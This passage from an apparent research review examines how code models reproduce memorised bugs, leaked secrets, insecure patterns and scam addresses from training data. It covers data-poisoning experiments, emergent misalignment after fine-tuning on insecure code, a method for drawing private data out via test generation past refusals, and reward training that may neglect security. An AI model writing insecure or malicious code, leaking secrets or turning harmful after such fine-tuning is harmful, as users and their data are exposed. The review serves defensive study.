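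Jesse and colleagues then added an automatically generated comment just before the missing line. The number of repairs rose from 2,267 to 5,149, while the number of repeated mistakes rose by only 20%. These comments partly revealed the answer, because the program that wrote them was given the repaired line. But comments generated from the faulty line also increased the number of repairs, by 71%. If Codex had only been reproducing one stored version, a misleading comment should not have led it to write the correct line so much more often.

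Guo and colleagues tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J. GPT-4o reproduced the exact mistake 152 times, which was 83% of its completions that the researchers classed as buggy. For Gemma-7B, the share was 15%. The abstract gives an average of 44%, but the figures for the seven models average about 37%. The other buggy completions did not match the mistake exactly but resembled it more than the repair. The researchers measured this by spelling and did not run the code, so some of those lines may have worked.

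GPT-4o had probably memorised the Defects4J bugs. Researchers have used this collection for years, so copies are easy to find online. GPT-4o completed 55% of the Defects4J lines with one of the two historical versions, but only 34% of comparable lines without a known bug. The other models showed no such gap. On newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in its training data, GPT-4o's rate of exact mistakes fell from 28% to 6%, while Gemma-7B's did not fall. The low sensitivity that Djiré and colleagues measured for Defects4J doesn't contradict this, because they tested open models, not GPT-4o.

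Even on the newer bugs, 30% of GPT-4o's completions were closer to the buggy code than to the fix, and 29% were closer to the fix. Guo and colleagues also tried taking the most typical answer from several models, but about half of the answers that resembled either version still resembled the buggy code. Different models therefore seem to make some of the same mistakes.

Of these studies, only the one by Asare and colleagues covers security flaws with CVE numbers. They deleted the vulnerable code from 153 files and accepted Copilot's top suggestion for each. The suggestion matched the vulnerable code exactly in 35 cases and the fixed code in 31. Three experienced programmers reviewed the rest and found some equivalent to one or the other, raising the totals to 51 and 39. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

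Asare and colleagues tested Copilot on 153 cases, all chosen because a human developer had introduced a vulnerability. They conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but it could hardly have done worse on these cases. They also did not check whether Copilot's code had any other vulnerabilities.

They doubt that memorisation explains the exact matches, since GitHub had reported a copying rate of only 1%. This argument is weak because GitHub's figure covers ordinary suggestions, while these prompts were the beginnings of real files from public projects. However, some of the matches did not require memorisation. Where the flaw was a missing check, Copilot could repeat it by carrying on with the next line. It repeated the flaw in every case of improper input validation (CWE-20) where its answer matched either version. Forgetting to check an input is one of the most common programming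 mistakes.

Copilot wrote the fix for 41% of the vulnerabilities published in 2019 but 16% of those from 2017, while the share in which it repeated the flaw hardly changed. The sample contains only 32 cases from 2019, so this may not be a real trend.

To separate recall from habit properly, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in whether they saw the vulnerable file, as Meeus and colleagues did for ordinary functions. None of the three bug studies did this, and the models they tested are now old. But newer models do recall repairs. Meeus and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bugs for models to fix, in 2026 after finding that leading models reproduced the official repairs almost word for word. A model could recall a flaw in the same way if its training data contains the flawed version more often than the repaired one.

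### Outdated code and library versions

Code can also stop working as its programming language changes. One passage that CodeParrot copied from its training data ends with a Python 2 print statement, which Python 3 rejects. A programmer would notice this error as soon as they ran the program in Python 3.

An outdated version number is easier to overlook. Most projects have a file that lists the libraries they need, often with exact versions, and public datasets contain many such files from years ago. A model trained on them could suggest Log4j 2.14.1, the last release before the fix for CVE-2021-44228, because that version was common at the time. This follows from how training works, but the bug studies do not measure it because they compare single lines of program code. Users are better protected from this than from a copied function, because Dependabot and similar tools can warn about the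 old version.

### Passwords, keys and personal data

The passage with the old print command also contained a user name and password for a machine, along with its public internet address. Yang and colleagues masked these details before publishing the example. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found names, email addresses and a set of access keys among the passages that models reproduced, but the keys were easy to find with a search engine.

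These were chance finds, but other researchers have looked for secrets deliberately, including Niu and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, and Huang and colleagues. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, point out that Niu's team relied on carefully designed prompts, many written by hand, for one model, Codex, which limited how much they could find. A later team generated its prompts automatically but, according to Ge and colleagues, mostly obtained invented values.

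Ge and colleagues looked for leaks indirectly, because a model may refuse to reveal somebody's password when asked outright. They had five commercial models write programs that handle personal data or passwords, then write tests for those programs. Programmers routinely ask for tests, and tests need sample data. The researchers collected the values in the tests and found an average of 92.6 confirmed leaks per model, up to 2.56 times as many as with earlier methods.

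Ge and colleagues counted a secret as "confirmed" if it passed three checks. Another language model first removed obvious placeholders. The researchers then searched GitHub for each remaining value and kept those with between 1 and 100 matches, since a value that appears more often is probably not private. Finally, two of them read the surrounding code and judged whether the value was real or just an example. The method misses secrets that people have since deleted from GitHub, so the researchers consider their count a lower limit.

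The figure could also be too high, because the models' training data is secret and a match on GitHub does not prove that a model memorised the value. A long random key would almost never match by accident, but a model can easily invent a common name or a simple password that somebody uses. The prompts also contained realistic samples, which may have helped the models guess. The total includes names, addresses and medical details as well as passwords and keys, so it is not a count of leaked credentials.

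The check establishes that a password or key appears in public code and looks real, but not that it still works. Searching GitHub directly would also be a much easier way to find a working password than questioning a model, as long as the password is still there.

Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023) argue in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* that people can remove data from the internet but not from a model that has already trained on it. The owner of a memorised password or key can replace it, which makes the model's copy useless, but people cannot replace their date of birth or medical history.

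Even a password that no longer works can lead users to write insecure code. Yang and colleagues note that a user may keep the suggested code and replace the password with their own, leaving it hard-coded in the program (CWE-798).

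## Whether insecure training code makes models write insecure code

Public code contains flaws, and models write code with the same kinds of flaws, but this alone doesn't prove that the data is the cause. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the link looks strong. Many programmers write small JavaScript web servers in a way that lets visitors read files outside the folder the owner meant to share (CWE-22). The researchers searched GitHub for this pattern and confirmed, by running the code, that 1,756 projects were vulnerable. They then asked several popular chatbots to write a small JavaScript web server, and 76 of the 80 programs had the flaw. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 still had it.

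The pattern dates from about 2010 and spread through forums and teaching material as well as projects, so the researchers can't tell which of these the chatbots learned it from. The mistake is also easy to make, because browsers tidy up web addresses before sending them, and a programmer who tests the server with a browser may see nothing wrong.

A model may write insecure code because it learned flawed patterns from its training data. It may also do so because the user asked for working code without mentioning security. A third possible cause is the training that follows pretraining. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward as the model attempts tasks. If the reward depends only on passing ordinary tests, the model isn't rewarded for adding protections that those tests don't check. All three causes can operate at once, so to isolate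 the effect of the data, researchers have to train the same model twice, on datasets that differ only in the flawed code.

### Removing flawed code before fine-tuning

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) did this with 4.4 million Python functions from the first version of The Stack, each paired with a description taken from its documentation. The functions were checked with Semgrep, a static analyser that compares code with known patterns. Of the 686 rules used, 582 concern security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) and found syntax errors in another 37,253. Only about a fifth of the flagged functions had a security issue. The most common problems were bad practices, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding.

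The researchers fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one copy on all the functions and the other on the 4,156,154 left after removing the flagged and broken ones. Both copies and the original model then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions, which were not in the fine-tuning data.

| | No fine-tuning | All the data | Cleaned data |
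|---|---|---|---|
| Functions that Semgrep flagged | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Issues of all types | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security issues (approximate) | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data reduced the share of flagged functions by almost two-thirds without noticeably lowering the model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests. In one example, which asked for a hash of a vehicle listing's number, the model trained on all the data used MD5, an outdated method, while the model trained on the cleaned data used SHA-256. Semgrep flags MD5 as a security issue, but it may be harmless in a program that only needs a short label for a car.

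Security issues fell by 45%, compared with 69% for issues of all types, so the 69% figure overstates the gain in security. Security issues were also rare to begin with, at about nine per thousand functions before cleaning and five per thousand after. The figures for security issues are calculated from the shares that Improta and colleagues report for each type.

The researchers used Semgrep both to filter the training data and to check the output, so the results don't cover flaws that Semgrep can't detect. Those flaws stayed in the cleaned dataset and weren't counted in the output. The researchers checked 400 of Semgrep's findings by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct, which suggests that false alarms were rare but doesn't show how many flaws Semgrep missed. A second analyser, or tests that try to exploit the code, would have given a more independent measure.

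The researchers also trained only once on each dataset. The large number of functions makes it very unlikely that the difference between the two models' code is due to chance, but two runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models. The researchers kept the saved version of each model that best predicted a separate set of functions, which was the second-to-last for the full data and the last for the cleaned data. Repeating both runs a few times would show how much of the gap comes from differences between runs.

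Imitation doesn't explain everything the models did wrong. About 65% of the issues in the output of the model trained on all the data were maintainability issues, such as an "if" statement whose two branches do the same thing. Most of these were of two kinds, both rare in the training set.

It is unclear how far the result applies to larger models or to pretraining. DeepSeek-Coder had been trained on two trillion tokens before the experiment, probably including plenty of flawed code, yet a relatively short period of training on cleaner functions reduced the flagged share from 7.09% to 2.16%. The code a model is trained on last may therefore have a large influence. Removing the same flaws from a pretraining corpus could have a larger or smaller effect, and testing that would require repeating pretraining.

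Xia and Alalfi ran a similar comparison with CodeT5, an older model. They trained one version on a full set of Python functions and another on the same set without the functions that Bandit had flagged. They tried only five prompts, and most of the output was too broken to judge. In one usable case, the model trained on the full set wrote code that pasted a user name into a database query, while the model trained on the cleaned set used the safe method. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak but supporting.

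### Adding vulnerable examples

In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of insecure training code by adding flaws rather than removing them. The experiment simulates an attack, but it needs no hidden cue and works equally well as a test of what flawed data does. They built a small dataset of Python snippets with English descriptions and wrote a safe and a vulnerable version of 255 of them. This let them replace safe versions with vulnerable ones without changing the descriptions, the tasks or the size of the dataset.

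The researchers trained three models and tested them on 100 descriptions that could lead to insecure code. When trained only on safe examples, none of the models wrote vulnerable code. With 20 vulnerable examples, about 2.9% of the training set, the rate of vulnerable code rose to 33% to 41% for CodeT5+, 12% to 33% for CodeBERT, and 6% to 9% for an older design without pretraining, depending on the type of flaw. Every five additional examples raised the rate for the two pretrained models by about 5.3 percentage points on average. With up to 40 examples, about 6% of the data, the highest rate was 81%.

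In some ways, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the filtering experiment. The output started from zero and changed with the amount of insecure training code, and the code was judged by people rather than by the tool that had selected the data. But each rate is based on only 33 or 34 test descriptions, so one answer changes it by about three percentage points.

The proportion of vulnerable code in the experiment is also hard to compare with that in a real dataset. The training set had only about 700 examples, so a model may have seen just one or two snippets for a given task. If one of them was vulnerable, it made up most of what the model learned about that task during fine-tuning. For each flawed file, The Stack v2 contains many sound ones that do similar things, and when it contains a simple Java bug, it usually contains the fix as well. Vulnerable code can therefore have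 far more influence when it makes up 6% of a small, targeted dataset than when it makes up 6% of a general one.

In a test reported in *Poison with Style* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on real vulnerable code from The Stack, which they had found with the analyser CodeQL. Afterwards, the models did not write significantly more code with some serious weaknesses, including cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and SQL injection (CWE-89). This may be because they had already learned from similar code in pretraining, so adding some more made little difference.

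### Vulnerable code in the prompt

A model is also given insecure code when a user asks it to work on an existing program that contains flaws. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools, tested whether this leads models to copy the flaws. It used 200 vulnerable functions in C and C++, covering 75 CWE types, and their repaired versions. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, received one version or the other with the same instructions. Some prompts told the model to imitate the pattern in the example.

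The models wrote vulnerable code only 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points more often when given a vulnerable example than when given the repaired version, depending on the model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Even with the repaired function, about 45% of their output was vulnerable. The researchers conclude that the flaws come from patterns the models learned in training.

The test could easily have missed a small effect. With 200 functions in each condition, a difference would have to reach about ten percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. In the average model, 48 functions had a flaw only after the vulnerable example and 31 only after the repaired one. These numbers lean towards copying, though the survey treats them as balanced. The researchers also used a prompted language model to find the flaws. In another of their experiments, the six models scored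 only 0.61 to 0.66 out of 1 at telling vulnerable functions from sound ones, and mistakes in detecting flaws tend to hide real differences.

Even a perfect version of this test would not measure what training on vulnerable code does. The probability that a model writes an output y can be written as

p(y | x, c; θ),

where x is the request, c is any code in the prompt and θ stands for the model's parameters. Adding a vulnerable function to the prompt changes c and leaves θ alone. The effect ends with the conversation, and a single example has to compete with everything the model has already learned. Training changes the parameters themselves, in small steps of the form

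θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest and η is the size of the step. Each step makes the code in the current batch a little more probable. If thousands of files contain the same mistake, thousands of steps push in the same direction, and the result affects every user whether or not their prompt contains insecure code. A model can therefore resist one bad example in a prompt and still have learned the same flaw from its training data.

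Insecure output can also increase when the extra training data contains no code. Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on comments from a public discussion dataset and had them solve the HumanEval problems. Ordinary comments raised the rate of warnings from the analysers Bandit and Pylint by 16% in relative terms, and toxic comments raised it by 34%. The solutions remained as correct as before. HumanEval's short puzzles contain little for an attacker to exploit, so many of these warnings may not matter in practice. But a rise in flagged code after fine-tuning does not prove that the training data contained flawed code. The comparison by Improta and colleagues avoids this problem, because both of their models were trained on millions of Python functions.

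### How secure is the code that models write?

In 2021 Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks based on the most dangerous CWE types, and roughly 40% of the resulting programs had vulnerabilities. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites this result in support of the common view that a model trained on public code reproduces its insecurity. It also cites a later analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that all the models made similar errors. Shared training data would explain the similarity, but so might similar requests and similar kinds of training.

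Early benchmarks often measured security with static analysers alone and did not check whether the code worked. Code that doesn't work can still be hard to attack, so newer benchmarks run each program against both ordinary tests and a real attack. The main measure is the share of programs that pass the tests and withstand the attack. BaxBench, by Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), tests models on writing complete web applications. In its first results, from February 2025, the best model wrote working code for about 60% of the tasks, and on average the researchers successfully attacked more than half of each model's working programs.

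In all seven model families tested in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), the newest model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest one. The study tested 32 models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five languages, and generated 100 programs per task. No family closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure. For OpenAI's main models, the gap shrank from about 31 percentage points with GPT-4o to 10 with GPT-5, then widened slightly to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote working code 94% of the time, but its gap was 28 points.

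Models have improved more on some types of flaw than on others. Nearly every model, old or new, wrote code that let attackers forge entries in a program's log (CWE-117). Some newer models also produced flaws that earlier versions had avoided.

Longer tasks based on real vulnerabilities are much harder. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects and removed the code around each one. Each vulnerability gave three tasks, 450 in total, in which a coding agent had to write the missing function, the whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. The best of the six agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code for 25.1% of the tasks. It succeeded at all three sizes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

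The researchers also repeated the test for four of the models with one extra sentence, which asked for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

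GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of 13 points on CWEval and 64 points here, so such rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, and every task concerns a place where a human programmer had already made a mistake. It therefore doesn't follow that three-quarters of everyday AI-written code is vulnerable. The attacks also took place in test environments, so the results don't measure how often users are harmed.

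### Data, requests and rewards

The reminder changed only the request, but it raised the success rate of three models by 15 to 21 points. Vague requests therefore explain a substantial part of these models' failures, since the models could already write many of the secure solutions when asked. Even with the reminder, most of the tasks still ended in broken or insecure code. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that security instructions helped much less, by an average of 4 points, and had no measurable effect on tasks that involve memory allocation in C. It suggests that models learned to omit the necessary checks because most C code on the internet lacks them. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing the training data.

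Lack of knowledge is not the main problem either. In another survey titled *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave four models 6,382 questions about the principles of secure programming, and their average scores ranged from about 86% to 97%. Yet one of the four, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote working and secure code for only 60.5% of the CWEval tasks. A prompt that mentioned security raised this to 72.3%. As an agent that could use files and run commands, the same model reached 91.6%. On BaxBench's full web applications, the agent scored only 41.8%, partly because many of its programs did not work at all.

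*Broken by Default* found a similar mismatch. When models reviewed their own vulnerable programs, they recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases. A model can thus learn from its training data both how to write a flaw and how to recognise it. Public code contains many programs with the flaw, while books, articles and security advice explain why it is dangerous. The model may draw on the code when asked to write a program and on the explanations when asked to review one.

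There is some more direct evidence for the role of training data in current models. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts from the benchmark by Wu, Ge and colleagues and concluded that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often rewrote the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. The agents could not have looked up the code, because they had no internet access and the researchers had removed the project's history. However, the experts based this conclusion on the agents' work and did not have models that had never seen the projects for comparison.

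A library's design can also influence what models write. Some CWEval tasks involve checking a signed token, such as one that proves a user has logged in (CWE-347). Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working programs in Go and 71% of those in C were insecure, but only 4% of those in Python. The Python library will not read a token unless the programmer states which signature method to accept, so almost every program did. Human programmers face the same requirement, so the Python examples in the training data probably include the safe step too. If so, a library's maintainers can improve both the training data and the models' code by making the unsafe version fail.

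Evidence about the effect of training rewards is mostly indirect. The six agents did best on flaws that careful programming prevents, such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory, and 34% of their attempts at those tasks produced working and secure code. For tasks where the code had to withhold private information, the figure was below 1%. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that this gap may result from training agents to pass tests, because ordinary tests can catch a crash but rarely check who should be allowed to see what. The training data could also explain the gap, since access rules are specific to each project and hard to learn from other people's code.

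Changing the reward has not reliably solved the problem. Patir and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with a version trained for security with reinforcement learning. After the training, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 41.2% to 30.3% on CWEval and rose from 3.8% to 4.6% on BaxBench. The CWEval score fell mainly because fewer programs worked. The comparison covers one training method and one fairly small model, so it doesn't rule out rewards as a cause. To test that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and include attacks in the tests for only one of them.

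### Harmful answers on other subjects

Betley and colleagues (2025, later published in *Nature*) took models that had been trained to behave safely and fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models began to write insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues called it emergent misalignment because training on a narrow task had changed the models' behaviour broadly.

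Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so additional training on code was not enough to produce the effect. The effect also did not appear when the training conversations presented the insecure code as educational. That code still had vulnerabilities, but the assistant had a legitimate reason to provide them. The models may therefore have learned from the original examples' implication that the assistant would give people dangerous code without telling them.

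Ordinary public code differs from this dataset in several ways. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure answers alone, whereas Semgrep found security issues in about 1% of the functions that Improta and colleagues collected. Code in a repository is also not an assistant's reply to a user. If it is insecure, the programmer probably made an honest mistake, and nothing in the file suggests an intention to deceive. Models usually learn from public code during pretraining, before developers train them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and that later training could remove or hide any effect on general behaviour.

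None of this proves that vulnerable code in a mixed corpus is harmless outside programming. Researchers could test this by training models on mixtures with different shares of insecure code and asking each model the same general questions. Improta and colleagues had a suitable pair of models, one trained with the flawed functions and one without, but tested only the code the models wrote.

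## Scam addresses that models have already learned

Criminals publish code and documentation that direct programs to the addresses of servers they control. If a model writes one of these addresses into an otherwise ordinary program, the user may send money or passwords to the criminals just by running it.

### A theft in November 2024

On 21 November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported losing about $2,500 after running a script that ChatGPT had written. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, retrace the conversation, which the trader made public. The trader wanted to buy a token on the Solana blockchain, and the first versions of the script were harmless. When the trader asked to buy through pump.fun, a popular trading site, ChatGPT wrote code that sent the wallet's private key to an unknown service. Whoever has this key controls the wallet. Legitimate services never request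 it, because the user's own program can sign a transaction and send only the signature. The trader fixed syntax errors in the script with ChatGPT over several rounds without noticing the danger. The wallet was empty within 30 minutes of the final run.

Pump.fun offered no official way for programs to trade, so the request had no simple correct answer. The fraudsters had posted documentation on GitHub, Postman, Stack Exchange and Medium that promised this function in nearly the same words as the trader's request. GitHub quickly removed the fraudulent repository after the trader reported it, according to *ChatGPT*, heise online's news report on the theft.

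*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, a July 2025 article by the security company Netcraft, describes dozens of GitHub repositories that promoted the service, some from fake accounts with detailed profiles. At least five developers had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, where anyone collecting training data could pick it up.

The theft is nevertheless weak evidence that a model had learned the address in training. The trader's screenshot includes a list of sources, according to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, so ChatGPT had apparently searched the web. The dates fit this explanation, because the fraudsters had registered the domain only two months before the theft, whereas the training data of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, ended in October 2023. ChatGPT more likely took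 the address from a bad search result, although Chen and colleagues present the case as an example of contaminated training data.

### Testing models with known scams

Chen and colleagues then tested whether models write scam addresses without searching the web. They started with two public lists of scam sites, from the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask and the security company PhishFort. Of about 307,000 addresses, 28,570 still led to readable pages. The researchers gave the text of these pages to three language models, which wrote about 265,000 programming requests on the same subjects.

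Four models whose training data ended in 2023 or 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote a program for each request. The researchers extracted every web address from the code and submitted it to three detectors: ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. They counted a program as malicious if any detector flagged an address in it. By this measure, about 44,000 of the 1.06 million programs were malicious. The rate averaged 4.24% and ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which models wrote the request and the code.

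All four models produced malicious programs for 3,150 of the requests. Of these, 1,991 named a known scam site and 1,159 did not. The researchers took a random 400 from the first group and all of the second, and three of them reviewed each request. They discarded 182 that did not call for code, such as requests to summarise a web page. The remaining 1,377 became a benchmark, which they gave to seven models released in 2025:

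| Model | Malicious, all 1,377 requests | Malicious, 1,035 requests naming no known scam site | Refused by content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

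Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead comes from refusing requests. On the 637 requests for which all seven models wrote code, its rate was 22.3% and GPT-5's was 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The problem extends beyond cryptocurrency, since almost half of the requests concerned other subjects, such as online shops, finance and collecting data from websites.

Common safety filters caught few of the malicious programs. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails caught at most 0.7% of any model's malicious programs, OpenAI's moderation service caught none of 3,452, and Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4%. These filters look for harmful content, but a program that contacts a scam site can look like any other program that contacts a website. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check its addresses reduced its rate of malicious programs from 50.0% to 29.4%. Chen and colleagues recommend looking up each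 address in a scam database after the model writes the code.

The experiment also found active scam sites that were on neither list. MetaMask confirmed 62 of them and added them to its own list.

### What the percentages measure

The 4.24% rate and the benchmark results come entirely from requests based on scam pages, so they are not rates for everyday programming. The researchers told the models that wrote the requests to use each page's distinctive keywords, so that a model answering the request would be likely to draw on that page. If one in 1,000 ordinary requests were of this kind, a rate of 4.24% would add only about four malicious programs per 100,000 requests.

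The 4.24% also includes requests that nobody reviewed, some of which named a scam site. If a model repeats an address from the user's request, that is not evidence that it learned the address in training. Chen and colleagues separate these requests in the benchmark but not in the overall rate.

The researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test. It includes only requests on which all four original models had failed. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again in November 2025, about two months later, it failed on only half of them. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. But some of the original failures may have happened by chance, and selecting only requests that had led to failures would then exaggerate the first failure rate. So although the failure rates of the 2025 models are all far below 100%, they don't show an improvement over the older models.

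The labels also have weaknesses. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, notes that the labels come from automated detectors, which can wrongly flag a legitimate site that criminals once hijacked. The detectors also overlap with the lists used to write the requests. In an example that Chen and colleagues print in full, ChainPatrol flagged several of the addresses only because MetaMask's list contained them.

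### Recalled or invented?

Chen and colleagues infer that the models absorbed scam addresses from their training data. They can't check this directly, because the developers have not published the data. Their main evidence is that models from different companies wrote many of the same malicious domains. All four original models produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, nearly 60% of the average model's total. The researchers attribute this overlap to the companies' use of the public web as a shared source.

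However, all four models had answered the same requests, and a request can contain most of the answer. In the printed example, the user asks for a script that works with a Bitcoin service whose name is a web address. The request was based on a scam page with a different address, but the address in the name also belonged to a listed scam. All four models and six of the seven newer ones used it. They could have done so without having seen the site. Grok's code labels the address as "assumed" and includes a note to check the documentation.

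The models agreed much less on full addresses, which include the part after the domain. They had only 1,119 in common, although one domain can have many. If they had memorised the scammers' documentation, more of the full addresses would probably match. They may have remembered the domain and guessed the rest.

On requests that named no known scam site, the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote malicious addresses 31% of the time, compared with 40% for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Small models usually memorise much less than large ones, so this modest gap fits the explanation that the models guessed the addresses at least as well as the explanation that they recalled them.

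Models do invent addresses. Netcraft asked GPT-4.1 family models where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Of the 97 domains they gave, 28 were unregistered or inactive and five belonged to unrelated businesses. In June 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that criminals later register some invented domains. It sent roughly 685,000 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million different addresses. Security systems rated 13,229 of them, or about 0.6%, as malicious.

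Unit 42 also monitored domains that nobody had registered yet. On 8 March 2026, both models generated made-up addresses at a domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. On 31 March, somebody registered that domain and set up a fake shop to steal payment details. In another case, the gap between generation and registration was 51 days. The models can't have learned these domains from scam pages, because the pages did not exist yet.

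Unit 42 concludes that its models invented the malicious domains in general, because it says both models are older than the registrations. This is convincing for the domains it had been watching, but it gives no dates for most of the 13,229 addresses. In one of its cases, a criminal registered a fake bank domain on 1 April 2025, two months before the release of one of the models. Some of the other addresses could therefore have been in the training data.

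The same uncertainty affects the 62 newly confirmed sites. Chen and colleagues reason that these sites had probably been active for over a year, because the models that produced their addresses had training data ending by August 2024. But if the models guessed the addresses rather than learning them from that data, the sites could be much newer.

Registration dates would settle some of these cases, because a model cannot have learned a scam site from its training data if the domain was first registered after that data's cutoff date. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) similarly counts a dead link in a chatbot answer as invented if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has no copy of it. For older domains, researchers could repeat the experiment with a model whose training data is public and search that data for each address. The strongest evidence of recall would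 be an address that is in the data and that nobody could guess from the request.

Models probably recall some scam addresses, because the web contains many scam pages and models remember repeated text well. But Chen and colleagues' experiment can't show how much of the 4.24% comes from recall. The newest models that they and Unit 42 tested date from 2025, so the rates may be different for current models.

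### Invented package names

Models also invent package names. Packages are libraries that programmers install by name from a public registry such as PyPI. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for somebody to install the package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

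Slopsquatting does not require poisoned training data, because attackers exploit package names that models invent by mistake. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that attackers can query popular models at scale and register the invented names that come up most often. Removing malicious code from the training data would not prevent this, although it could reduce the number of scam addresses that models recall.

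The largest early study, by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), collected over a million package recommendations from 16 models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the test with the same prompts on newer models and still found a threat, as its title indicates. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found no invented package names in 76% of runs.

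Half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged already existed on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil", which a model can easily use as the package name for the image library Pillow because Python programs load that library under the name PIL. A registered lookalike isn't necessarily malicious, but checking only whether a package exists wouldn't flag it.

### Fake popularity on GitHub

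Some teams, including BigCode and the makers of daVinci-LLM, consider how many stars a repository has when they choose training code. *SantaCoder* (2023), from an earlier BigCode project, tested a minimum of five stars. But stars can be bought, usually in batches of 50 or 100.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a search of GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that gave a single star and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within a short time. The search found about six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had probably run a campaign to obtain them. At the peak, in July 2024, such repositories made up 16.7% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars that month.

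Most of these repositories seem to have been traps for users. By January 2025, 90% had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Many had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. One that the researchers could still examine was described as a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were suspect. The researchers could not inspect most of the deleted repositories, so they inferred the purpose of these from their names and from similar repositories still online.

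Fake stars could help such code pass a popularity filter, but He and colleagues did not look for it in training datasets. Its short life makes it less likely to be collected. About 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, and World of Code has only a small portion of the deleted ones. Malicious repositories that stay online longer are more likely to enter a dataset. The researchers found several that were still available after losing all their stars. A filter that requires stars would now reject these, but anyone who copied them earlier could have recorded the inflated count.

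## Deliberate poisoning of code models in experiments

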